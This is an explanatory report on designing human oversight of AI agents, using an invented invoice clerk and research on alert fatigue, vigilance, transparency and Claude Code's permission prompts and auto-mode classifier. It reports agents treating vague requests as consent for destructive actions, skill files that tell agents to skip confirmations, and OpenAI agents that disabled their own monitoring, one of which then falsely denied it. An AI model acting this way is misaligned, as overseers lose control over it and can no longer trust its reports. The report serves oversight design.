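Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied why clinicians stop accepting alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. They tested two explanations. One was overload, in which people have too much to sort through, much of it uninformative. The other was desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it.

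About a quarter of the drug alerts repeated one the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder, such as a prompt about an overdue test, fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder in the same visit, and by 10 per cent with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results point more to overload than to desensitisation, though a complicated patient both triggers more reminders and gives the clinician more reasons to decline each one.

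If the same holds for agents, a designer should worry less about the clerk's total workload than about how often the agent interrupts her over one invoice and repeats questions she has already answered. An agent that asks about a missing delivery note at four separate steps should instead ask once and reuse the answer for that invoice.

When fatigue makes people stop reading, they choose the click that lets them carry on working. A doctor's click overrides the machine and a clerk's approves what it proposes, so fatigue has opposite effects on the record in the two settings.

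### Permission prompts

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. In its manual mode, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's August 2026 article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of these prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

People may be reading the prompts even though they approve 97 per cent of them. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent. The two figures also come from different tasks. A user may reject a plan because she would prefer another approach, but she has little reason to object to a command that runs a routine test. The contrast does suggest that people are more willing to refuse when a question concerns something they have a view on.

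Users also remove the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules that were nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that adds too many approval gates may therefore end up with fewer working ones than if it had added only a few.

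Approval rates cannot show what people miss, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. A known mistake that someone puts into the work as a test, like this command, is a *planted error*. Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated reviewer. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

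| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and the automated reviewer caught 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level.

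A person who clicked through the same prompts as these testers would have added almost nothing to the reviewer's checks. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through, or about 5 per cent (bottom of the middle column). Together they would have stopped 943 commands, against 937 for the reviewer alone.

There are good reasons not to treat 13.6 per cent as a general estimate of human attention. Anthropic sells the agent, which is more useful to customers when it runs unattended. The testers had no code of their own to lose and might reasonably have assumed that the test environment was disposable. The planted commands were "clearly dangerous", and an automated reviewer may catch those more easily than mistakes that require knowledge of a particular business to spot. The article also gives no figure for how often the testers refused harmless commands, which is the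 other half of their performance. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated than they do in ordinary work.

Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, but so could a change in which testers were answering. A tester who approves everything gets through 50 prompts sooner than one who reads them, so people who never read carefully may have answered a disproportionate share of the late prompts.

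The invented clerk knows her suppliers and is responsible for the money, so she might do much better than the testers. But given the experiment's results, it is hard to defend an arrangement as safe simply because a person approves each action.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

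### How an automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the reviewer sorts the agent's actions:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead as well, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control, which keeps earlier copies.
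3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that either allows or blocks the action. This includes most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It must determine what the action would actually do and whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code), and the agent prepares to delete several from the shared server. The classifier should block this because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

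The check has two stages. A fast one gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower one reasons through the actions that the fast stage flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the fast stage alone flagged 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and adding the slow stage cut this to 0.4 per cent. But on a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, adding the slow stage raised the share that the check allowed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

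These figures are from March 2026, and the 17 per cent is much less certain than the other. It is based on 52 cases, which gives a standard 95 per cent interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. The user has an advantage over the classifier in judging consent because she knows what she meant.

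When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally receives the refusal with the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. Control returns to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the program stops. Most false alarms therefore lead to one extra attempt and interrupt nobody.

For the invented company, that order would be wrong for payments. If a reviewer blocks a transfer to an unfamiliar account, the company wants the clerk to telephone the supplier rather than have the agent look for another way to pay, so a single block should be enough to alert her.

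Anthropic doesn't recommend leaving everything to the automated reviewer. In March, it wrote that automated review does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully. In August, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although it had just reported a human detection rate of 13.6 per cent. That advice is consistent with the low rate if carefully reviewing a few important changes is a different activity from answering a stream of prompts, which is also the argument for requiring approval for only a few actions.

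### What a filter does to the queue

The value of a filter depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous, a person who has to approve every action gets one dangerous request in 1,000.

Now suppose that a filter with the March error rates checks the actions first and passes on only those it flags. It flags 0.4 per cent of the 9,990 harmless actions, about 40, and 83 per cent of the dangerous ones, about 8. The person gets about 48 requests, and about 17 per cent of them are dangerous. In general,

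share of requests that are dangerous = d(1 − m) ÷ [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f]

where d is the share of all actions that are dangerous, m is the share of dangerous actions that the filter misses, and f is the share of harmless actions that it flags.

At three minutes each, 48 requests take 2.4 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000. About one request in six now deserves a refusal, so the person has a reason to expect trouble when the agent stops. With the same filter, the queue changes as the agent gets better or worse:

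| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Requests that reach the person | Share of requests that are dangerous | Dangerous actions the filter misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 123 | 68% | 17 |
| 10 | 48 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 41 | 2% | 0.17 |

If the agent improves from 10 dangerous actions to one, the person still reviews almost as many requests, but nearly all of them are now false alarms. The filter then needs a lower f to keep the requests worth reading. A company that upgrades its agent but not its filter could bring back alert fatigue without noticing.

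A filter in front of a careless person can also be worse than no filter. Suppose she refuses 13.6 per cent of the dangerous requests she gets, the rate in Anthropic's experiment. With no filter, she stops about 1.4 of the 10 dangerous actions. With the filter, she stops 13.6 per cent of the 8.3 it passes on, or 1.1, because she approves most of the dangerous actions it flags and never sees the ones it misses. If the shorter queue lets her refuse 80 per cent, she stops 6.6, but the company would have to measure whether she improves that much.

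A filter that blocks without asking anyone stops all 8.3 harmful actions, along with the 40 harmless ones. Automatic blocking is better for actions the company would never want, such as sending its supplier list to an outside address. Asking a person makes sense only when approving the action might be the right decision.

These error rates are for software commands. A filter for invoices could do much worse, because a payment matched to the wrong purchase order does not look dangerous the way deleting a shared database does. The filter could recognise the mistake only by checking the order against what the supplier delivered.

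### Where to put the gates

Governments and companies have begun to converge on selective approval. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a Singapore government framework that calls for human approval in four circumstances: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries that the user has set. Their report is a companion to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of priorities for AI safety research. The list is reasonable, but software cannot test for "high stakes" until someone defines it. A designer can mostly do so by asking whether an action can be reversed and how far its effects reach.

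An action that someone can easily undo rarely needs to wait for approval. Claude Code's reviewer allows edits inside a project for this reason. In the invented company, the agent can draft a letter or enter a bill in the ledger, and the clerk can correct either later. Sending the letter or releasing the money is harder to undo, so it is more likely to need approval. Sometimes a designer can make an action reversible instead of requiring approval, for instance by holding outgoing letters for an hour. Like recalling a payment, holding a letter helps only if the clerk finds the mistake in time.

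Reach means how many people, records or later actions a mistake would affect, and whether it would affect anyone outside the company. An action that moves no money can have the widest reach. If the agent replaces a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's, every later payment to that supplier goes to the fraudster but looks normal. Requiring approval for the change of details lets the clerk review it once, when she could check the new details by telephone, instead of reviewing each payment after the evidence of the change is no longer in view.

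An approval rule that limits single actions should also limit their total. If the agent may pay up to 5,000 pounds without asking, it can pay an 18,000-pound bill in four instalments of 4,500 without the clerk seeing it. She should get a request when the total passes the threshold.

The rejection rate for plans suggests that agents should ask for approval of the plan where possible. If the agent proposes to clear a backlog by paying every regular supplier before checking deliveries, the clerk can reject that in one sentence. She might never notice the problem from 300 separate, ordinary-looking payment requests. But approving a plan should not count as consent to everything the agent then does. The classifier's typical mistake was to treat a general instruction as permission for a particular dangerous action. A plan should therefore list its irreversible steps, and the agent should still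 wait for approval before taking any irreversible step not listed.

The clerk may also need options other than approve and reject. Suppose she agrees that a supplier is owed money but knows that the amount should be lower. An edit option would let her correct it, but without one she may approve the wrong amount to avoid starting again. Bengio and colleagues describe several designs already in use. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject a proposed action. Amazon's version can hand control back to the person to change details or add missing information. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

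Applied to the invented company, these rules might produce the following gates. The weekly counts are invented too.

| The agent must stop before it | Reason for the gate | Requests a week |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a supplier's bank details | Affects every later payment | 15 |
| Pays a new supplier for the first time | Nobody has confirmed the account | 25 |
| Pays one supplier more than 5,000 pounds in a week | A large loss that may be hard to recover | 60 |
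| Sends a supplier a message that follows no template | The company cannot take it back | 10 |
| Carries out a plan that departs from the usual routine | One decision covers many invoices | 2 |

The total is 112 requests, which take 5.6 hours at three minutes each. That leaves the clerk 2.4 of her eight hours to look at payments that no gate stopped.

The person approving requests will also need other checks. Suppose four of the week's ten serious errors involve one of the five actions that require approval. Even if she judged every request perfectly, she could stop only those four. If she caught 70 per cent of them, she would stop an average of 2.8. A duplicate payment of 800 pounds to a regular supplier would pass every gate. A sixth gate to catch it would require her to review hundreds of small payments. A simple program that holds any invoice with the same supplier, number and amount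 as an earlier one would work better. Her time should go to requests that need her knowledge or authority.

### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

An approval gate works only if the agent stops at it. A company can write the gate as an instruction to the agent, such as "ask the clerk before changing bank details", or build it into the payment system so that no change takes effect until the clerk approves it. A written instruction is easier to add, but other instructions can contradict it.

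Many agents now load *skills*, reusable instruction files for particular tasks, which people copy from one another. Sanko and Tian examined 1.53 million English-language skills from public collections of software in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026). They looked for lines that reduce human control, for example by telling the agent to proceed without confirmation, skip a safeguard, act without reporting, or keep going where it would otherwise stop. They retrieved candidate lines with 36 search patterns, labelled 2,097 of them individually, and trained a detector to classify the rest.

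About one skill in 17 contained such a line, roughly 88,000 in all. Lines that add oversight were more common, appearing in about one skill in six. But 70 per cent of the loosening lines applied unconditionally, rather than only in automated tests or in cases the user had authorised. A third of them switched on an option that suppresses permission prompts. Another 27 per cent told the agent to skip a confirmation, and 16 per cent told it not to stop.

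Lines that loosen oversight were more common where a mistake could do more damage. Among skills with similar amounts of text about oversight, those that ran system commands, installed software or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing such a line. They did not compensate with more lines that add oversight. Sanko and Tian think most skill authors wanted convenience and meant no harm, since waiting for a person is presumably most tedious in this kind of work.

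The study measured what the files contain, not what agents do after loading them, and an agent's software may enforce an approval prompt regardless of what a skill contains. The definition is also broad enough to include instructions such as "don't stop at the first failure". Still, the total is more likely too low than too high. In a separate check, Sanko and Tian estimated that their search patterns had found only about a third of the loosening lines, though that estimate is very uncertain.

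Ordinary security checks are a poor defence because they look for malicious content, and these lines contain none. Neither of the two skill scanners that Sanko and Tian tested caught more than 46 per cent of the lines that loosen oversight, and most of the scanners' warnings were about something else. When the researchers gave their own definitions of oversight to the AI model behind the scanners, it caught 61 per cent of the lines, and 71 per cent of its warnings were correct. A company can run the same check on every instruction file before an agent loads it. Earlier users are unlikely to have fixed a popular file, because more than nine in ten edited copies left the lines about oversight unchanged.

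Suppose someone at the invented company installs a skill for clearing invoice backlogs, and it includes an instruction to complete all updates without asking. If the rule that changes to bank details need approval exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent now has two conflicting instructions and may follow either. If the payment system itself requires the clerk's approval from an account the agent cannot use, the agent still can't make those changes without it.

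## Show the overseer what is needed to judge the work

Even when the agent cannot bypass an approval gate, the clerk needs enough information to decide whether to approve. Suppose the agent asks to change a supplier's bank details. If the screen shows only the supplier's name and two buttons, she can do little more than guess. If it also shows the old and new account numbers, the email that requested the change and the telephone number already on file, she can ring the supplier to check that the request is genuine.

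### How a wrong method can give a plausible result

A finished result can hide that the agent chose a bad plan or didn't follow a good one. In the laboratory where one fly represented a whole group, for example, the agent skipped a step, but its numbers still passed.

Passi and Singh describe another task in the same laboratory in which errors could be even harder to see. An agent had to label each frame of a video according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. It calculated the leg tip's speed from its position in each frame, smoothed the speeds because the raw signal was jagged, and counted the leg as in the air when it moved faster than a cutoff. The agent also had to use a second file to discard frames in which the fly was not walking, because flies move their legs when grooming too.

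The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described an error that can occur when an agent passes data between two programming languages. Python numbers the first item in a list zero, and MATLAB numbers it one. If the agent overlooks this, every label can shift by one frame, even though the code runs without errors and the graph looks reasonable.

Ryo first checked a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. Passi and Singh recommend cues like this over a display of everything the agent does. An expert can use them to see quickly whether the analysis still fits its subject. But no single cue is enough. The lines would still alternate after a one-frame shift, so someone would have to catch that error another way, for instance by comparing a few labels with the video.

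Something similar could happen in the invented company. Suppose the agent copies account numbers from a list and slips by one row, so each supplier's money goes to the next supplier. The amounts and the total are right, and every account belongs to an approved supplier. The clerk could spot the error at a glance if the screen showed the account holder's name beside the supplier's, but probably not otherwise.

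### What experienced developers look at

Software developers have been among the first to hand whole tasks to agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of oversight work:

- **Control set in advance.** Developers wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete. Some simply kept the default settings.
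- **Joint planning.** They drafted a plan with the agent, split the work into small pieces, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves.
- **Live monitoring.** They watched the agent's log and could stop it, but they rarely did this. They were more likely to notice trouble from an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run.
- **Later review.** They read the changed code, ran tests and asked for corrections. They talked about this work more than any other.

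Two of these happen before the agent starts, so an overseer needs to see the agent's settings and plan as well as its results. But more detailed planning makes the agent more expensive to run. In a small experiment at the fly laboratory, the agent did slightly better with a detailed prompt than with a sparse one, but it used more computing.

Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code. One spent a long time understanding a program just to change a font size. The developers also had more to read after each correction, since the agent might have altered something else while fixing the first problem. Showing what has changed since the last review would help with that.

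The developers relied on four shortcuts to save time. Many treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, but an agent can depart from a good plan, so this covers only half of the goal-plan-execution gap. Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, though one developer pointed out that people would then have to take full responsibility for the tests. The one-fly analysis passed the laboratory's numerical check, which shows why.

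They also skimmed code, explanations and summaries for anything odd, and they tended to trust the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful if the agents make unrelated mistakes, but the same forged email could fool both.

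Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. Their interviews cannot show how common the shortcuts are or how many errors get through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. Most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they seldom watched the agents live. Someone overseeing an agent that runs for hours has more to read and more reason to watch it live.

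### Transparency in a nuclear control room

Engineers use *automation transparency* to mean letting operators see what an automatic system is doing, why, and with what effect. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson tested it in three simulator experiments with licensed nuclear crews, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*.

Two of the experiments studied automation of single components, such as a controller that regulates a temperature or an interlock that blocks an unsafe action. The new displays showed the automatic activity next to the component concerned. Operators also had dedicated displays for examining controllers and programs, and received spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of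 17 studies, reports that crews with these aids responded faster to faults, detected more abnormal readings, achieved more of their goals and found the tasks less complex. They rated their own situation awareness higher only when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the remaining experiment, automation carried out the procedures for starting up the whole plant. Two extra displays showed the current step, any alerts, upcoming actions and past activity. The researchers found no improvement in situation awareness, workload or the crews' success in reaching their goals. Crews with the extra displays detected fewer abnormal readings and checked less of the plant's information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to follow the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention.

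Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about extending the principle to automation that acts like an agent. But the start-up experiment differed from the others in several ways. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's slides on a 2009 start-up study, apparently the same one, the operators were unfamiliar with automation that took control of a whole plant. The researchers also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty. The lack of benefit could therefore be due to where the displays were placed or to the operators' inexperience, rather than a general failure of transparency for agents.

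The invented invoice agent is more like the start-up automation than a temperature controller. A live panel that scrolls through the agent's steps might distract the clerk from the invoices. It seems safer to put information about the agent next to the payment it concerns, as the component displays did.

Hiding the automation can be much worse. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had software that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing left it out of the crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. In both accidents a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots struggled against a system they could not see. Skraaning and colleagues still think hidden automation can be right, as with a car's stability control,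 which silently corrects a skid. An agent that makes ten serious errors a week is not reliable enough to run that way.

### The case that transparency pays for itself

People disagree about whether more automation makes failures harder to handle, but those who think it does have a reason to value transparency. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) asks whether transparency could be a "free lunch" that helps people when automation fails without reducing the benefit when it works.

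His evidence comes from air traffic control experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati with 48 participants who all had experience of the work. A decision aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft into conflict with another nearby. Everyone had the usual radar view from above, and half also had a side view showing altitudes. Those with the side view did a little better in routine work and much better when the aid first failed. They also knew more about the airspace when the researchers questioned them.

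The side view showed the aircraft themselves, whereas the extra displays in the nuclear start-up experiment mainly showed what the automation was doing. A controller who can see the third aircraft doesn't need to understand why the aid overlooked it. This difference might explain why the side view helped and the extra displays did not, although the tasks differed in many other ways. For the invented clerk, it suggests showing the delivery note before the agent's reasons for thinking the goods arrived. Wickens adds that the full experiment has yet to be done, because this one did not test failures of a less automated aid.

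Meta-analyses have reached different conclusions about whether transparency improves performance. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises one by Sargent and colleagues, which found a large average benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. The paper also notes that transparency made people depend more on the automation, which is dangerous when the automation is wrong. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, could not conclude from ten comparable studies that transparency improves performance on average.

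The two analyses may partly have measured different things. Sargent and colleagues counted displays of the raw data as transparency, while Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, defined it as disclosing information about the automation. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed the quality of the pooled studies or whether journals had favoured positive results. In an experiment reported in the same talk, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine-learning model. There was no evidence that showing them the model's rationale improved performance, trust or workload.

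The 2022 review found that transparency tended to help people judge automated proposals correctly, and to help people who supervised automation and could step in. It found no clear pattern for people who only monitored. The result for proposals is encouraging for approval gates, though the participants in 12 of the 17 studies were not experts in the work.

### Recent experiments with people who supervise agents

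In newer experiments, researchers have tried to separate the effects of different kinds of information. Many use a simulation in which an automated adviser recommends a plan for uncrewed vehicles and the participant decides whether to follow it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, transparency helped people use the adviser correctly, but information about its confidence did not. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. That result somewhat supports showing the clerk the agent's proposed decision together with the documents.

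More information can also change how people check. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but participants verified the automation less and no longer took extra time over risky decisions. The paper presents this as a benefit because people reached equally good decisions with less effort. For a company already worried about people approving work without reading it, the risk is that they may rely on a good explanation instead of checking.

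The benefit of transparency may depend on who is reading. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency made people more accurate only if they scored higher on a measure of attention. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an automatic collision-avoidance system. Transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness, but even these experts needed more time to understand the information when it included the system's reasoning.

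These tasks are more like a single approval request than a review of an agent's work over a day. They give designers a reason to test each addition to the screen, because extra information can take time or reduce checking without improving decisions.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

An agent can describe its work fluently even when the description is inaccurate. One developer in the interviews estimated that an agent was wrong about its reasons 10 per cent of the time, and said it sounded so confident that they could not tell when. Passi and Singh warn that agents' explanations of their actions can be incomplete or deceptive in ways that are hard to detect. They consider an agent's narration of its actions a poor substitute for a usable record.

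In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied it.

An overseer cannot always judge the work by reading the agent's reasoning as it works. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

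Visible reasoning can still be useful. If the agent in the example writes that it will skip the delivery check to finish by Friday, the clerk has a good reason to stop it. But if it doesn't write this, she can't conclude that it did the check. She needs the document system's log, which records every file the agent opens and which the agent cannot edit. She can tell from the log whether the agent opened the delivery note, but not whether it drew the right conclusion from it.

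### Choosing what to put on the screen

A complete record is rarely practical to read. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

The main alternatives reveal different errors. The reading times below are invented, for one payment by the invented agent.

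| What the clerk sees | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can hide | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace of the agent's steps | A skipped check, or a second order the agent never opened | One bad step among many ordinary ones | 3 minutes |
| The agent's summary | A conclusion that contradicts something she knows | Anything the agent leaves out or misreports | 10 seconds |
| List of changes to payments and records | A second payment, or an edit nobody requested | An ordinary-looking payment made for a wrong reason | 15 seconds |
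| Source evidence, with the invoice, order and delivery note side by side | A wrong match, or goods the company sent back | A convincing forgery | 45 seconds |
| Stated uncertainty | A conflict the agent noticed | A confident mistake | 2 seconds |

Reading time matters because it limits how many payments the clerk can check. In the earlier example, she had 2.4 hours a week left after handling approval requests, and six serious errors lay among about 900 payments that no gate had stopped. If she picks payments at random, then on average

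errors found = 6 × (payments read ÷ 900) × share of errors the view lets her spot

The shares in this table are assumptions too:

| View | Payments she can read in 2.4 hours | Share of errors she spots | Errors found a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 48 | 90% | 0.3 |
| Agent's summary | 864 | 5% | 0.3 |
| List of changes | 576 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Source evidence | 192 | 80% | 1.0 |

The trace and the summary do equally badly here, because she can read few of the traces and learns little from the summaries. Source evidence does best, but not by much. A list of changes would do better if it let her spot more than about 27 per cent of the errors. A company can measure how long reviews take by timing a few, and what share of errors reviewers spot by planting some.

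Whether source evidence helps also depends on who selects the documents, since the agent may leave out a second possible order. So an ordinary program should fetch every open order from that supplier. The overseer should also be able to open the full trace for the few payments that still look wrong.

The agent's stated uncertainty could help her choose which evidence to open. If the 192 payments the agent is least sure about contain three of the six errors, she would find 2.4 of them on average, compared with 1.0 from a random selection. But if the agent is confident about most of its mistakes and those 192 payments contain only one, she would find 0.8 on average, fewer than by choosing at random. Until the company knows whether its own agent tends to be unsure about the payments it gets wrong, she should spend part of her time on payments the agent was sure about.

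## Keep attention on errors that seldom occur

Good evidence on the screen helps only if someone examines it properly. The hypothetical clerk can miss a bad payment for three reasons. Her attention may have faded after an hour of reading invoices. She may have stopped opening most payments because the agent is nearly always right. Or she may open the bad payment, look at it for as long as she likes and still overlook the mistake because she rarely finds one. Researchers identified these problems in different experiments, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

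### Attention fades during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer step round a dial and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Researchers call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. In later experiments on many other tasks, it was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

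Attention declines over time, but it doesn't collapse at the half-hour mark that Bainbridge cited. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories in which people caught roughly 67 to 85 per cent of signals at first and 50 to 75 per cent by the end. But those people had about 30 signals an hour to find, while the clerk may go half a day without a serious error to find.

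The review also describes a long dispute about why watchers come to report fewer errors. They may have become worse at telling errors from ordinary events, or they may want stronger evidence before speaking up. Researchers try to separate the two by also counting false alarms, because more cautious people make fewer of them. Two studies published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions. Watchers may also have looked away or started daydreaming, which is hard to distinguish from caution because it too reduces both correct reports and false alarms. The cause affects which remedy a designer should choose. Rest might help a clerk whose mind has wandered, but a cautious clerk needs an easy way to query a payment that looks only slightly odd.

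Professionals do not always show the decline. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) tested whether they need that limit. In a laboratory, 71 professional screeners inspected bags for an hour, some with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and some without. Neither group became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. In a four-month field study, screeners who worked for up to an hour caught fewer threats as time passed, but only when they had to inspect images quickly.

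Threats appeared in at least one in eight of the laboratory images, far more often than in real luggage, so that part of the evidence may be too optimistic. The task may also have helped, because a screener has to give a verdict on every bag, whereas Mackworth's watchers could stop paying attention without anyone noticing. The clerk's work is more like the screener's if she has to accept or query each payment she opens, and more like the radar watchers' if she watches the agent's log scroll past.

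### People check a steady machine less

The main experiments on complacency used a simple flight simulator. People steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored four gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch any fault the system missed. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a version with 24 participants and 16 faults in every ten minutes. For half the participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or 9 faults caught out of 16. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

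At first, both groups caught similar shares of the faults that the automation missed. After 40 minutes, people with the alternating system were catching more than 80 per cent, while people with the constant one still caught few. When the researchers switched the automation off near the end, the second group improved but did not catch up. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the same pattern after about 20 minutes, in two experiments with 40 people in all. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the faults very efficiently, whether the system's reliability varied or not.

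These people could do the monitoring, but they gave their attention to the other two tasks. In the 1992 version, the researchers had told them to focus on those tasks, so they may have neglected the monitoring partly because they were following instructions. But both groups had the same instructions, so this cannot explain the gap between them.

The invented agent gets 99 payments in 100 right week after week, and the clerk has other work, so both conditions for complacency are present. However, the experiment does not show that a more reliable machine makes people more complacent. Participants did about equally badly whether the constant system caught 14 faults or 9. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a real difference, and neither system was close to 99 per cent reliable.

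### People overlook what they rarely find

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When one image in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30 per cent. The target stayed on the screen until they answered, so blinking or briefly looking away does not explain the misses.

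Some of these misses may be hasty clicks. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* notes that Fleck and Mitroff reduced the effect by letting people correct their last answer, which is a good reason to give the clerk an undo button. But hasty clicks are unlikely to explain all the misses. General tiredness is also unlikely to explain them all, because people looking for two kinds of target at once miss more of the rarer kind, as *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports.

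The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Adding them slowly kept cancer rare, at about 1 per cent of all cases. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 images in one laboratory session, where the cancer rate was 50 per cent.

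| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

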